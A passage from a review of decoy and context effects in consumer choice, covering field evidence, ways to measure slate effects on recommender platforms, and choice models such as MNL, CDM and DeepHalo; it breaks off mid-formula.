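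Rafai and colleagues also report Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For the target and the competitor, the data are about 39 times as likely if there is no effect as they are under the alternative hypothesis. But the alternative assumes effects of around 0.7 standard deviations, which would be enormous for an event that happens 2 percent of the time. The Bayes factors are therefore evidence against a large effect but provide little evidence about a small one.

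Rafai and colleagues also tested for effects in subgroups, splitting the searches by the number of itineraries, the time left before departure, the price of the cheapest flight, the user's device, and how similar the two highlighted flights were in price and duration. Of the 36 resulting comparisons, one was significant at the 5 percent level, and about two would be expected by chance. Among searches made more than 28 days before departure, 2.26 percent of users selected the target and 1.72 percent the competitor. Among searches made closer to departure, 1.63 percent selected the target and 2.03 percent the competitor, but this difference was not significant. In further exploratory tests, they found a gain for the target in Germany. They decline to interpret such results because they ran so many tests.

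Several features of the site may have weakened the decoys. All of them were already in the full list, so the experiment varied only whether the site highlighted them. Users of either version could have compared the same flights, although few people are likely to study a list that averaged 38 itineraries. A flight that is slower and more expensive than another may also leave at a better hour or belong to a preferred airline, and a user who cares about these things would not see it as the worse option in every respect. The site tried to limit this problem by picking the decoy with the departure time closest to the target's, but it could not create an ideal decoy, as researchers can in a laboratory. Users could also go to another site at any time.

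### Positive results from subscriptions, diamonds and wine

Kato and colleagues studied pixivFANBOX, a Japanese service where fans pay artists and other creators a monthly subscription. Creators can add decoy plans at will. A creator might offer a plan at 300 yen and another with better rewards at 500 yen. Some add a decoy at 1,000 yen with the same rewards as the 500-yen plan, which is the target.

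Creators who add such a plan may differ from those who don't, so Kato and colleagues randomly chose which creators to encourage to add one. From 8,578 creators who had two plans and no decoy, they e-mailed 7,584 to suggest a decoy plan and did not e-mail the other 994. Of the creators who were e-mailed, 4.4 percent added a decoy, compared with 0.9 percent of the others. If the e-mails affected sales only by persuading creators to add decoys, then dividing the difference in sales between the groups by the 3.5-point difference in uptake gives the effect of a decoy on sales for the creators who were persuaded.

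The article reports a gain of about 5.7 percent for creators in the middle half of the sales range, but its statistics don't support this figure. The estimated effect on the natural logarithm of sales is 5.75, which would multiply sales by more than 300. For all creators together, the estimate is 5.43, which would multiply sales by more than 200, and is not quite significant (p = 0.054). That estimate implies that creators who got the e-mails sold about a fifth more on average than those who didn't, although the e-mails led only 3.5 percent of them to add a decoy. This difference more likely arose by chance or because the e-mails changed something else, perhaps by prompting creators to promote their work.

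The sample is another reason for doubt. The analysis leaves out creators without sales before or after the e-mails, and the e-mails could have affected who had sales afterwards. The stated exclusions also don't match the final count of 3,952 creators.

The pattern also doesn't look much like an attraction effect, which should move subscribers from the 300-yen plan to the 500-yen plan and raise the average payment. In the full sample, the number of subscribers rose significantly but the average payment didn't. The 1,000-yen plan may not be a decoy for fans, since choosing it gives more money to an artist they want to support.

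Kato and colleagues' earlier, non-random comparison of 10,000 users comes closer to measuring the choice itself. They compared new subscribers to creators who later added a decoy with new subscribers to creators who didn't. Before the decoys appeared, both groups were about equally likely to choose the target. Afterwards, the odds of choosing it were 1.71 times as high where there was a decoy. But in the statistical model, this ratio can fall as a user subscribes to more creators, and 1.71 applies to a user with a subscription count of zero. The published coefficients imply a ratio of about 1.17 at a count of one and 0.80 at two. The result is therefore better evidence that the effect varies between users than that it is large.

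Wu and Cosguner (2020), in *Profiting from the Decoy Effect*, studied a market where decoys arise without anyone planning them. A large online jeweller lists thousands of diamonds from different sellers, and prices change constantly. According to UBC Sauder, Wu's business school, a better diamond sometimes costs less than a worse one. A 1.05-carat stone may then dominate a one-carat stone, which makes the smaller stone a decoy.

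Wu tracked the sales of each diamond, and the two researchers fitted a model to estimate how often shoppers notice such a pair and how much this affects sales of the better stone. *Profiting from the Decoy Effect* estimates that shoppers notice the decoy only 11 to 25 percent of the time, but that the better stone sells faster when they do. If noticing a decoy doubled a diamond's rate of sale, for example, the average increase across all shoppers would be 11 to 25 percent.

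A diamond that dominates others is usually a bargain, and bargains sell quickly whether or not a worse stone is nearby. No one assigned decoys to diamonds at random or observed whether shoppers noticed them, so the estimate depends on how well the model separates the decoy's effect from the appeal of a low price.

The largest of these studies concerns wine. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, analysed 3.6 million purchases by 755,158 loyalty-card holders at a British grocery chain between August and October 2019. They identified 20 pairs of popular wines in which one was cheaper and the other better, using average ratings from the wine app Vivino to measure quality. They then compared how customers divided their purchases between the two wines as the other wines on sale varied. A wine did better when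 it dominated the rest of the selection, but preferences changed by only about 1 percent. The effect also depended on customers' purchase histories.

The shop's records didn't show what was on the shelves, so Devine and colleagues inferred each store's daily selection from the wines customers bought there that day. This method is likely to miss the best decoys, because hardly anyone buys them. It also can't rule out that stores with different selections have customers with different tastes.

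Another problem is that they defined decoys by comparing each target with the average of the other wines, and a wine can dominate an average without dominating any actual bottle. Suppose the target costs £8 and is rated 3.8, and the other two wines are a £5 bottle rated 3.2 and a £12 bottle rated 4.1. Their average is £8.50 and 3.65, so the target is cheaper and better than the average. But it costs more than the first bottle and is rated lower than the second, so it dominates neither and is just the middle option. Some of the 1 percent could therefore be a compromise effect.

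### Decoys in personalized recommendations

An obviously inferior decoy may make people doubt a recommender's whole list, a problem it doesn't cause on a shop's shelf. People expect a shop to stock some poor products, but a list headed "recommended for you" implies that every item is there because it suits them.

Mousavi, Adamopoulos and Bockstedt (2023), in *The Decoy Effect and Recommendation Systems*, tested decoys in a randomized laboratory experiment. Adding a decoy increased demand for the target when the recommendations were not personalized, as in the classic experiments, but reduced it when they were. *Personalization and the Decoy Effect* (Mousavi, Bockstedt and Adamopoulos, 2021), a shorter report on the research, describes choices among films from a real recommendation system and reports a similar drop under personalization. For recommendations that were not personalized, it reports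 only that the decoy did no harm.

The laboratory participants were mostly students, with an average age of 19, so the result needs to be tested on a live service. The test would also have to establish how visible the personalization must be for the effect to occur. A video feed may be highly personalized without any label to remind people of it, and someone who scrolls past a dull video may not blame the system.

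A system that filled slates with poor items to promote a target could lose sales because its recommendations looked bad, even if no one recognized the decoys as a sales tactic. The flight results are hard to explain this way, since the panel's main labels were "Cheapest" and "Fastest", which don't imply any knowledge of the user.

### What separates the positive results from the null ones

One difference between the positive and null field results is the strength of the study design. The flight experiment, which found no decoy effect, was the only one to assign decoys directly at random on a live platform.

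| Setting | Source of the decoys | Random assignment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Existing itineraries, highlighted by the site | Yes | No detectable effect |
| Subscriptions | Plans added by creators | Of e-mails, not decoys | Positive, but too large to be credible |
| Diamonds | Price differences between sellers | No | Positive when shoppers notice |
| Wine | Differences in stores' selections | No | About 1 percent |

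The results are still compatible if the average effect is small. If shoppers on a real site notice the dominance only 11 to 25 percent of the time, as in the diamond study, and the decoy has no effect otherwise, the 9.2-point gain found in 1982 shrinks to between 1.0 and 2.3 points. This rough calculation combines very different settings, but the result is about the size of the effect reported for wine, and the flight experiment was too imprecise to detect an effect that small.

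Visibility is therefore the best-supported condition. Laboratory participants see two or three options side by side, while the flight site returned dozens. A recommender must also find a decoy in its catalogue and place it near the target. If the target is on the first screen and the decoy on the third, most users will never compare them. Rafai and colleagues found no stronger effect in shorter lists, but even in the shorter half of their median split, many features other than price and duration could influence choices along with the decoy.

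Comparable attributes matter too, as the experiments with ratings and pictures show. A platform that sells data plans or hotel rooms by price and score resembles the laboratory more than one that recommends songs. Experiments cited by Rafai and colleagues support this, as they found the attraction effect in imitations of a crowdfunding campaign and of shopping sites for speakers and restaurant menus. However, the participants knew they were in a study and had not come to buy anything.

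Studies disagree on whether slow, careful choice weakens the effect. Kato and colleagues review studies in which it was stronger among people who were mentally tired or relied on intuition. In the research that Davis-Stober and colleagues summarize, however, context effects were more reliable when people had time to deliberate. The flight experiment doesn't resolve the disagreement. Its only significant result among the main subgroups was for trips planned well ahead, and splitting searches by trip price made no difference.

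Devine and colleagues point out that even a 1 percent change in choices can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars to a large retailer. An individual shopper would choose a different bottle about once in a hundred purchases. An average this small can hide larger effects in opposite directions. Rafai and colleagues suggest that if the reversal they found between early and late searches is real, a site could sell more of the faster flights by showing decoys for the fastest flight to people who search early and decoys for the cheapest to people who search late. An algorithm could learn such a rule from users' responses, although the evidence for this particular rule is weak.

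## Measuring slate effects on a platform

A platform has far more data than any laboratory, but most of it comes from slates that the platform picked to suit each user. To measure slate effects reliably, the platform can log whole slates, test whether choices violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), randomize the companions while keeping the target and competitor fixed, and analyse every session, including those in which the user chose nothing. A session is one showing of a slate to one user.

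### Logging the whole slate

Many recommender logs contain only what people clicked or bought, so an analyst can't tell whether a person rejected an item or never saw it. According to *FINN.no Slates Dataset* (Eide, Frigessi and colleagues, 2021), most models trained on clicks alone assume that the user could see every item in the catalogue.

A dataset from FINN.no, a large Norwegian online marketplace, covers 37.4 million sessions over 30 days. Each record lists the items the user scrolled far enough to see and the item they clicked, or a special entry for no click. In the original data, 76.3 percent of sessions had no click. FINN.no kept a random tenth of these, so they make up 24.4 percent of the published data. To recover the true rate, an analyst has to count each of them ten times. The published slates also don't reliably preserve the order of the items, which makes it hard to separate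 slate effects from position effects.

Krause, Deriyeva and colleagues (2024), in *The Relevance of Item-Co-Exposure For Exposure Bias Mitigation*, measured how a model's rankings change when it ignores the alternatives shown with each chosen item. Each participant made 40 choices, each from four educational courses. The researchers then built pairs of training sets from these choices. Five selected courses had appeared beside popular alternatives in one set of each pair and beside unpopular ones in the other. For models that ignored the alternatives, this difference typically changed a course's estimated rank by 8 to 10 places out of 50. Models that used the whole slate, including MNL, showed almost no change. Existing methods for correcting exposure bias didn't help, apart from one whose predictions were close to random. These methods learn from records of chosen items, which don't include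 the alternatives. The size of the shift depends on how strongly the researchers varied the competition, so it isn't an estimate for real platforms.

A useful log records the items shown, the user's choice, and each item's slot, price, picture and label as the user saw them. It also records the user information the system used to choose the slate and the probability with which the system picked that slate, because an analyst needs both to correct for personalization.

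### Testing for violations of IIA

The simplest test checks whether the ratio of A's choices to B's is the same on two slates, such as one with a decoy and one without. The analyst counts the choices of A and B on each slate and applies a chi-squared test to the four counts. In an example with 1,000 people choosing from each slate, A and B each get 50 percent without the decoy, while A gets 56 percent and B gets 41 percent with it. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand tries.

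Testing IIA for a whole catalogue is much harder. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) reviews the best-known general tests, including the Hausman-McFadden and Small-Hsiao tests. These fit a model to the data with and without one of the items and check whether the estimates for the others change. In simulations, the tests often rejected IIA in data that satisfied it, even in extremely large samples, and often failed to reject it in data that violated it.

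Seshadri and Ugander also prove that any general test needs a lot of data. If d is the total number of items across all the slates tested, counting an item once for each slate it appears on, the number of choices needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to the square root of d. When the test covers all possible slates of two or more items, d is 5,110 for a catalogue of 10 items and about 10.5 million for 20, so this doubling of the catalogue raises the minimum number of choices about 45-fold. The minimum is high because a violation could occur on any slate, and a general test has to be able to detect it. The minimum is much lower if the analyst tests only a few slates, such as those containing a particular target and competitor.

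*Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues, 2025) combined many small tests of this kind. In a similarity choice, a person sees a reference item and picks the option most like it, as a shopper might when looking for something similar to a product they own. The items were 100 pictures of food. In the first survey, 207 people answered questions that the researchers had designed in pairs. The two questions in a pair shared a reference item and two options but had different third options. In one pair, choices shifted towards the kiwi when the third option was a strawberry, and towards the raspberry when it was a pear. This is the similarity effect, since the added fruit hurt the option whose colour it shared.

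For the second survey, the researchers drew four options at random for each of the 100 reference items. They also asked four shorter versions of each question, leaving out a different option each time. Each version received about 30 answers.

Corrêa and colleagues applied two tests to both surveys. The classical test fits an MNL model, with one score per option for each reference item, and measures how far the actual answers are from the model's predictions. The Bayesian test, a posterior predictive check, uses the same model but allows for uncertainty in the scores. The researchers repeatedly drew plausible scores, simulated a new survey from them, and counted how often the simulated answers fitted the model as badly as the real ones.

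| Survey | Classical test, p-value | Bayesian test, p-value | Typical shift in an option's score between slates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed questions | 0.000015 | 0.041 | 0.29 |
| Random questions | 0.00002 | 0.0056 | 0.21 |

Both tests reject IIA in both surveys. This evidence depends on combining the questions, because the Bayesian test didn't reject IIA for any single reference item once the researchers adjusted the threshold for the number of tests. The last column comes from a second Bayesian model, in which an option's score can shift from one slate to another. A shift of 0.29 multiplies an option's weight by about 1.3. When the researchers fitted this model to simulated data without violations, the estimated shift was only 0.05.

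Relative to the overall spread of scores, the shifts were about as large for random questions as for questions designed to produce them. If this is also true of purchases, platforms should expect slate effects in ordinary slates, not only in those with a carefully placed decoy. But judging which foods look alike is a different task from deciding what to buy.

Mixed tastes could also explain the result. To test this, Corrêa and colleagues calculated how unusual each person's answers were and compared the most and least unusual people. They could reject the hypothesis that everyone judged similarity in the same way (p = 0.03), but not after removing one outlier (p = 0.27). They conclude that the violations probably come from the slates. However, the test could miss a population split evenly between two ways of judging, because nobody's answers would stand out as unusual.

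### Why logs alone mislead

The food surveys showed people randomly chosen options, but a platform's recommender selects options using data about each user's tastes. In *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021) show that this selection can create an apparent context effect even when nobody's preferences depend on the slate. They call this choice set confounding.

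In their example, people choose a pet. A quarter of them are cat people, who pick the dog a quarter of the time. The rest are dog people, who pick it three quarters of the time. Nobody wants a fish, so adding one to the slate changes no one's choice. But cat people see the slate with a fish only a quarter of the time, while dog people see it three quarters of the time. With 1,600 people, the log would look like this:

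| Slate | Cat people | Dog people | People who pick the dog | Dog's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | 300 | 300 | 75 + 225 = 300 | 50% |
| Cat, dog, fish | 100 | 900 | 25 + 675 = 700 | 70% |

Adding the fish to the slate seems to raise the dog's share by 20 percentage points, which would violate regularity. If everyone saw the same slate, the dog's share would be 62.5 percent with or without the fish.

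Fixed preferences can't violate regularity if the people who see each slate have the same mix of tastes, but personalization removes that condition. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that a mixture of people with fixed preferences can then produce any pattern of choices. In their proof, each possible slate has its own group of users, who see only that slate and whose tastes match the shares observed on it. So no pattern in a log can establish a context effect without information about the users or how they came to see their slates.

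The problem also appears in real data. In a survey of San Francisco commuters that researchers often use to test choice models, 72 percent of 1,661 people whose options didn't include a bicycle drove alone, compared with 83 percent of 829 people who had the same options plus a bicycle. The bicycle probably didn't make driving more attractive. The researchers who prepared the data inferred people's options from their circumstances, for instance by including driving only for people with a licence and a car in the household.

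Tomlinson and colleagues found that a model with context effects fitted these data significantly better than one without. Once both models included the commuters' characteristics, the improvement shrank by about three quarters and was no longer significant (p = 0.08). Data on shopping trips gave a similar result.

They describe several ways to correct for the problem. The first gives more weight to choices from slates that a user was unlikely to see. In the pet example, someone with a one in four chance of seeing their slate gets a weight of 4, and someone with a three in four chance gets a weight of 4/3. On the slate without a fish, the 300 cat people then count as 400 and the 300 dog people as 1,200, matching the population's true mix. The dog's share becomes 1,000 out of 1,600, or 62.5 percent. The slate with a fish also gives 62.5 percent after weighting.

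This weighting requires the analyst to know everything about the user that influenced the slate. A platform may know this, because it has the recommender's inputs. Every type of user must also have some chance of seeing every slate being compared. If a recommender always shows a given type of user the same ten items, no weighting can make up for the slates those users never saw.

Another approach includes users' characteristics in the choice model, which amounts to comparing cat people with other cat people. The characteristics then have to capture all the relevant differences in taste, which is usually a stricter requirement than explaining how the system picked the slates. Combining the two corrections works if either set of assumptions holds, but it gives less precise estimates.

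In Expedia hotel searches, Tomlinson and colleagues found that context effects stayed highly significant after they accounted for characteristics such as the number of children in the party. But these characteristics reveal little about a person's taste in hotels, so much remains uncertain. Weighting reduced the apparent context effects of price but did not eliminate them. It also made users seem less sensitive to price in general, probably because someone who sees only suitable hotels can take the cheapest, whereas the cheapest on a random slate might be in the wrong part of town.

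If the analyst knows nothing about the users, the slates can indicate their tastes, since a person who is often shown romantic films probably likes them. Tomlinson and colleagues used data from an online shop to group shoppers by the slates they were shown, then fitted a separate model to each group. This predicted purchases better than a standard model of mixed tastes. However, the method can't make predictions for new users, and better predictions on existing slates don't prove that the model would be accurate on different ones.

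### Randomizing the companions

Random assignment removes the need for these assumptions. The platform runs its recommender as usual and finds the sessions in which it would show both the target and the competitor. It then randomly chooses one of the items shown with them. Because the platform selects the sessions before making this random choice, each version of the slate goes to the same mix of users, apart from chance differences. All the other items, including the target and competitor, keep their slots, prices, pictures and labels.

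It is usually better to replace a decoy than to remove it, because removal would shorten the slate or move other items. A good design has three versions of the slate: one with a decoy for A, one with a decoy for B, and one with a companion that neither A nor B dominates. IIA predicts the same ratio of A to B in all three. Differences in taste among users can break that prediction even in a randomized experiment, so the analyst should also check whether replacing the companion with an item's decoy raises that item's share by more than the companion's own share. Fixed preferences can't explain a rise that large.

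Assigning users to conditions is simpler than assigning sessions, because a slat­e that someone saw yesterday may affect what they choose today. The software described in *StreamingBandit; Experimenting with Bandit Policies* (2016) kept each participant in an online decoy experiment in one of three conditions: no decoy, a decoy in a random position, or a decoy whose position the software adjusted in response to earlier choices. The adaptive condition may find a stronger decoy, but the random one makes it easier to measure the effect of each position.

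*Investigating Mere-Presence Effects of Recommendations on the Consumer Choice Process* (Köcher, Jannach and colleagues, 2016) shows why an analyst should measure more than the target's share of choices. In two imaginary online shops, 164 people chose among 18 backpacks and 239 chose among 24 hotels. Half of them saw one item, drawn at random, marked as a recommendation. Of these, 6.7 percent chose the recommended backpack and 3.8 percent the recommended hotel, about what chance would give. But the chosen backpacks averaged 2.26 kilograms when the recommended one was among the lighter ones, compared with 2.60 kilograms when it was among the heavier ones. The recommendation seems to have made people more likely to choose similar items.

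In an ordinary log, this pattern could arise because a good recommender suggests light backpacks to people who already want them. The random draw rules out that explanation. However, the experiment varied which item the shop highlighted, not which items were on the slate, and the participants, mostly students, didn't buy anything.

### Why every session counts

Dropping sessions in which the user chose nothing can undo the randomization. The companions shown with A and B may affect whether people choose at all, and if they do, the people who made a choice may differ between the versions.

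Suppose each version of a slate has 10,000 sessions. With a neutral companion, 150 people choose A and 150 choose B. With a decoy, the list looks worse, and 60 of the people who would have chosen B leave without choosing anything. A still has 150 choices, but B has only 90, so the total falls from 300 to 240. A's share of choices therefore rises from 50 to 62.5 percent, which looks like a strong attraction effect even though no more people chose A.

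Statisticians call a variable like "made a choice" a collider, which *A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) defines as a variable that two or more others affect. Here, those are the companion and the user's tastes. Keeping only sessions in which the user made a choice therefore creates a link between companion and tastes that the random draw had removed. If the analyst instead keeps only sessions in which the user scrolled past all three items, and the companion affects how far people scroll, the two groups again differ. The main analysis should report how often users chose A, B, another item or nothing, each as a share of all sessions in that version.

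### How many sessions a test needs

Suppose the target gets 25 percent of choices with a neutral companion, and the platform wants to detect a rise to 27 percent. It accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and wants 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. A common approximation for the number of choices needed in each version, or arm, of the experiment is

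n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the average of the two shares and d is the difference between them. With p = 0.26 and d = 0.02, this gives about 7,700 choices per arm. If 3 percent of sessions end in a choice, the platform needs about 257,000 sessions per arm.

That calculation is for A's share of choices. If the companion doesn't change the total number of choices, the same rise is from 0.75 to 0.81 percent of all sessions, and the formula gives about 344,000 sessions per arm. This safer analysis needs about a third more data because the number of people who choose anything also varies by chance.

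| Target's share of choices | Sessions that end in a choice | Sessions per arm, analysing choices only | Sessions per arm, analysing all sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to 27% | 3% | 257,000 | 344,000 |
| 25% to 26% | 3% | 1.0 million | 1.35 million |
| 25% to 27% | 0.77% | 1.0 million | 1.35 million |

The effect in the second row is closer to the roughly 1 percent that Devine and colleagues found for wine. Halving the effect quadruples the required sample. The last row uses the click rate from *RARD II* (2018), a dataset of research-article recommendations in which 0.77 percent of 13.5 million lists received a click. Every sample in the table is larger than that of the whole flight experiment.

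These figures treat sessions as independent. If the platform assigns users to versions and the same people return, it needs more sessions, because one person's choices tend to be alike. Few pairs of items appear together often enough to provide such samples, so a platform can combine many targets and competitors in one experiment, using a rule fixed in advance to pick each decoy.

### Slate effects in learned preferences

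Choice set confounding makes differences in taste look like slate effects, but slate effects can also look like differences in taste. Suppose people like A and B equally, but A appeared with its decoy on every slate in the log, so A got 56 percent of choices and B got 41 percent. An item-level model can fit this ratio only by giving A a higher utility than B, with a gap of log(56/41), or about 0.31. It then predicts that A would beat B by 58 to 42 percent on a slate with only those two items, when the true split would be even.

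Logging the whole slate doesn't solve this problem. It lets MNL correct for strong and weak rivals, as in the experiment with courses, because such rivals don't change the ratio between the other items' choice probabilities. But a decoy changes that ratio, which MNL assumes is constant. Krause and Oosterhuis found a related problem in simulations, where choice models were more vulnerable to exposure bias when their assumptions didn't match how users chose.

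The recommender now promotes A over B everywhere. If it keeps showing the decoy beside A, the next round of data has the same shares, and retraining gives 0.31 again. More data only makes the estimate look more certain. If the decoy appears on half of the slates, and each kind of slate gets the same number of choices, the estimated gap falls to log(106/91), or about 0.15, which is too small for the slates with the decoy and too large for those without it.

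An item's score learned from clicks therefore partly reflects which items are usually shown with it, even if the model allows for competition, as MNL does. A platform can check for this by fitting the same model separately to each arm of a randomized experiment. If the gap between A's and B's scores is 0.31 in the arm with the decoy and close to zero in the arm with a neutral item, the platform shouldn't treat 0.31 as a measure of how much more people like A.

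## Choosing a model that can represent slate effects

An item-level model credits A alone for choices that its decoy helped produce. To separate A's own appeal from the decoy's effect, a model needs a term for that effect, and MNL has none. Models that extend MNL range from those that add one number per group of similar items to neural networks that take the whole slate as input. More terms let a model represent more kinds of slate effect, but estimating them requires more data, and choice data can't determine some of them at all.

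### A term for every companion and every combination

The most general model writes the utility of item i on slate S as

u(i, S) = a(i) + Σ b(i, j) + Σ c(i, jk) + …

Here a(i) is the item's own value. The first sum runs over every companion j, and b(i, j) is the effect of j on i, which can be positive or negative. The second sum runs over every pair of companions, and c(i, jk) is the effect that j and k have together beyond their separate effects. Further terms cover groups of three or more companions. Weights and shares are then computed from the utilities as in MNL.

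With all its terms, this formula can reproduce any set of choice probabilities. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* credits the idea to Batsell and Polking (1985) and counts the free parameters as terms are added. For 100 items and no outside option, MNL, which uses only the items' own values, has 99 free parameters. Adding the pulls raises this to 9,899, adding the pair terms raises it to 490,049, and the complete model has about 6 × 10^31.

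*DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) matches the three classic effects to the signs of particular terms. In the attraction effect, the term for the decoy's influence on the target is positive. In the similarity effect, the term for an item's influence on others like it is negative. In the compromise effect, the term for the joint influence of the two extreme options on the middle one is positive, because together they make it more appealing.

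In the headphone example, adding the decoy D changed the shares of A and B from 50 percent each to 56 and 41 percent. A pull of log(56/41), or 0.31, from D on A would produce this ratio. When the shop instead added A in a second colour, each colour of A sold half as much as B, which corresponds to a pull of −0.69 on A.

A positive pull breaks IIA but doesn't always break regularity, because the decoy also takes some sales. If A and B start with equal shares and D pulls only on A, A's share rises only if the exponential of the pull is greater than 1 plus the ratio of D's weight to B's. In the example, the exponential is 1.37 and the threshold is 1.07, so A's share rises.

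### What the data leave open

The 56 to 41 ratio shows only that D's pull on A is 0.31 higher than its pull on B. The shares would be the same if D had no effect on A and made B less appealing by 0.31, so these choices can't show that the decoy made A more attractive.

An outside option can help. In the earlier example of a decoy that drove people away, A kept its 150 choices in 10,000 sessions while B fell from 150 to 90. Measured against leaving, the decoy lowered B's appeal by about 0.5 and hardly changed A's. But this assumes that the decoy doesn't change the appeal of leaving. If it made the whole site look worse, the appeal of leaving may have risen by 0.5, and A's appeal must then have risen by about as much for A to keep its 150 choices.

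The compromise effect shows that even the number of terms can be arbitrary. Suppose people split evenly between any two of A, B and C, but choose B half the time and A and C a quarter each when all three are available. A pair term of 0.69 for B, with every other term zero, would explain this. A model without pair terms would also explain it if A and B raise each other by 0.69, B and C do the same, and A and C have no effect on each other. The increases cancel when only two options are present, but B receives two of them when all three are. Both models give the same probabilities for every slate of these items, so no amount of choice data could distinguish them.

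The data can identify how much a companion changes the balance between two other items. Zhang and colleagues call this the relative context effect. For a companion D, it is the log of the ratio of A's share to B's with D present, minus the same log without D. In the headphone example, it is 0.31 no matter how it is divided between A and B. In the compromise example, C's effect on B relative to A is 0.69 under both models.

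### Nested logit

Nested logit is the cheapest step beyond MNL. The analyst sorts similar items into groups called nests, and the random terms of items in the same nest are correlated, so someone who unexpectedly likes one bus probably likes the other. Each nest G has a parameter λ between 0 and 1. If I(G) is the sum of v(j)^(1/λ) over the nest's items on the slate, the probability of choosing item i from that nest is

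P(i | S) = [I(G)^λ / sum of the same quantity over all nests] × [v(i)^(1/λ) / I(G)].

The first bracket is the probability of choosing the nest, and the second is the probability of choosing the item within it. Suppose a car and two identical buses each have a weight of 1, with the buses in one nest. When λ is 1, the model is MNL and each option gets a third. When λ is 0.5, the car gets 41 percent and each bus 29 percent. As λ approaches 0, the car's share approaches 50 percent.

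Nested logit with 100 items in ten nests adds only ten parameters to MNL's 99. However, the analyst has to choose the nests. A decoy would normally share a nest with the target it resembles, and the model would then predict that the decoy takes more from the target than from the competitor, which is the opposite of the decoy effect. Nested logit also always satisfies regularity because it gives each item a fixed utility.

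A model by Krause and Oosterhuis has a similar limit. It learns the shape of the random term from the data instead of assuming MNL's curve. But it keeps utilities fixed and assumes the random terms are independent, so it can't represent nests or attraction effects.

### A pull for each pair of items

The context-dependent random utility model, or CDM, keeps the pulls and drops the higher-order terms. It has n(n − 1) − 1 free parameters for n items. *Choosing to Rank* (2018) points out that the CDM, despite its name, isn't a random utility model, because an item's utility depends on what else is present. That dependence also lets it represent an attraction effect.

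A catalogue of a million items would need about a trillion pulls, and most pairs would never appear together. The low-rank version therefore gives each item two short lists of numbers, one for how it responds to companions and one for how it affects them. The model calculates the pull of j on i by multiplying i's first list by j's second, entry by entry, and adding the results. With n items and r numbers in each list, the model has 2nr parameters. For 100 items and lists of five, it has 1,000 parameters instead of 9,899. It can also estimate a pull between two items that have never shared a slate.

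CDM can also be used to test IIA, by checking whether adding the pulls improves the fit by more than chance would. *Discovering Context Effects* tried this on simulated choices among six items. When IIA was true, the test rejected it slightly less than 5 percent of the time, as it should. A similar test based on the complete model rejected IIA far too often unless the dataset was very large.

*Discovering Context Effects* proves that CDM's parameters can never be identified from slates of a single size, which is a problem for platforms that always show the same number of items. On slates of ten, for example, raising an item's own value by 0.9 gives the same predictions as adding 0.1 to the pull that each of its nine companions has on it. On a slate of four, the first change still adds 0.9, but the second adds only 0.3. Data from more than one slate size can solve the problem. For example,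 seeing every possible slate of three and of four would be enough to identify the parameters.

An analyst can get a single answer by adding a penalty for large parameters, but the choice between versions then depends on the penalty rather than the data. Randomly swapping one companion for another avoids this problem. It measures how much the swap changes people's preference for A over B, and this change is the same in every version that fits the data.

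### Pulls that depend on features

Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, let features such as price and star rating produce the slate effects. In their linear context logit, the importance of each feature depends on the average features of the slate:

u(i, S) = (θ + M x̄) · x(i)

Here x(i) lists the item's features, x̄ is their average over the slate, and θ holds the basic importance of each feature. Each entry of the table M gives the effect of one feature's average on the importance of another. With d features, the model has d² + d parameters (30 for five features), regardless of the catalogue's size. It also applies to items that nobody has chosen yet.

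Tomlinson and Benson give an example with restaurants that differ in price, speed and wine, where people care more about wine and less about speed when the slate is expensive. When the slate has only Burger Express and Steak Deluxe, 88 percent choose Burger Express and 12 percent choose Steak Deluxe. Adding Château Caviar, which is as expensive as Steak Deluxe, raises the average price. The shares become 56 percent for Burger Express, 29 percent for Steak Deluxe and 15 percent for Château Caviar. Steak Deluxe's share more than doubles when an option is added, which violates regularity.

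The model can be identifiable even when every slate has the same size, as it is in a survey where each person saw ten kinds of sushi. The slates must vary enough in their average features, and the items on them must differ enough from one another.

The main weakness is that companions affect a choice only through their average, so the model can't represent whether any one item dominates another. If a companion goes from slightly worse than the target to slightly better, it stops being a decoy, but the prediction barely changes.

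Tomlinson and Benson also propose a decomposed version with 2d² + d parameters. It mixes d separate models, each responding to the average of one feature. It can also capture differences between groups of people, but it is harder to fit because the procedure can get stuck on a solution that isn't the best.

| Model | Parameters for 100 items | Can represent an attraction effect? |
|---|---|---|
| MNL | 99 | No |
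| Nested logit, ten nests | 109 | No |
| CDM | 9,899 | Yes |
| Low-rank CDM, lists of five | 1,000 | Yes |
| Linear context logit, five features | 30 | Partly, through averages |
| Decomposed version, five features | 55 | Partly, through averages |
| All terms | 6 × 10^31 | Yes |

In 276,593 hotel bookings from Expedia, Tomlinson and Benson found that people chose more expensive hotels when the slate had higher star ratings. People who saw more hotels on sale also seemed willing to pay more. They describe these findings as correlations, and their two measures of performance support different explanations. Adding context effects to MNL improved the fit, measured by likelihood on the full dataset, about four times as much as allowing for mixed tastes. But allowing for mixed tastes helped much more in ranking hotels for new searches, where the booked hotel was on average 38.6 percent of the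 way down the list with MNL, 38.0 percent with context effects and 32.0 percent with mixed tastes.

### Neural models and DeepHalo

Neural networks can learn pulls that aren't linear in the features, and Pfannschmidt and colleagues describe two designs. FETA uses one network to score each item alone and another to score it beside each companion, then adds the average of the pairwise scores to the item's own score. FETA is a flexible version of the model with pulls only. FATE averages the whole slate into a single list of numbers and scores each item against that summary.

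FATE is much faster than FETA for long lists. Its prediction time grows in proportion to the number of items, while FETA's grows with the square (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier, 2018, *Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions*). For 500 candidates, FETA must consider nearly 250,000 ordered pairs. But FATE's network can combine its summary of the list with each item in any way, so an analyst can't separate the effect of one accompanying item from the joint effects of several.

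DeepHalo aims to keep the flexibility while limiting how many companions can act together. It first turns each item's features into a list of numbers, z⁰(i), and then updates this list in layers:

zˡ(i) = zˡ⁻¹(i) + average over h of [Z(h) × φ(h, z⁰(i))]

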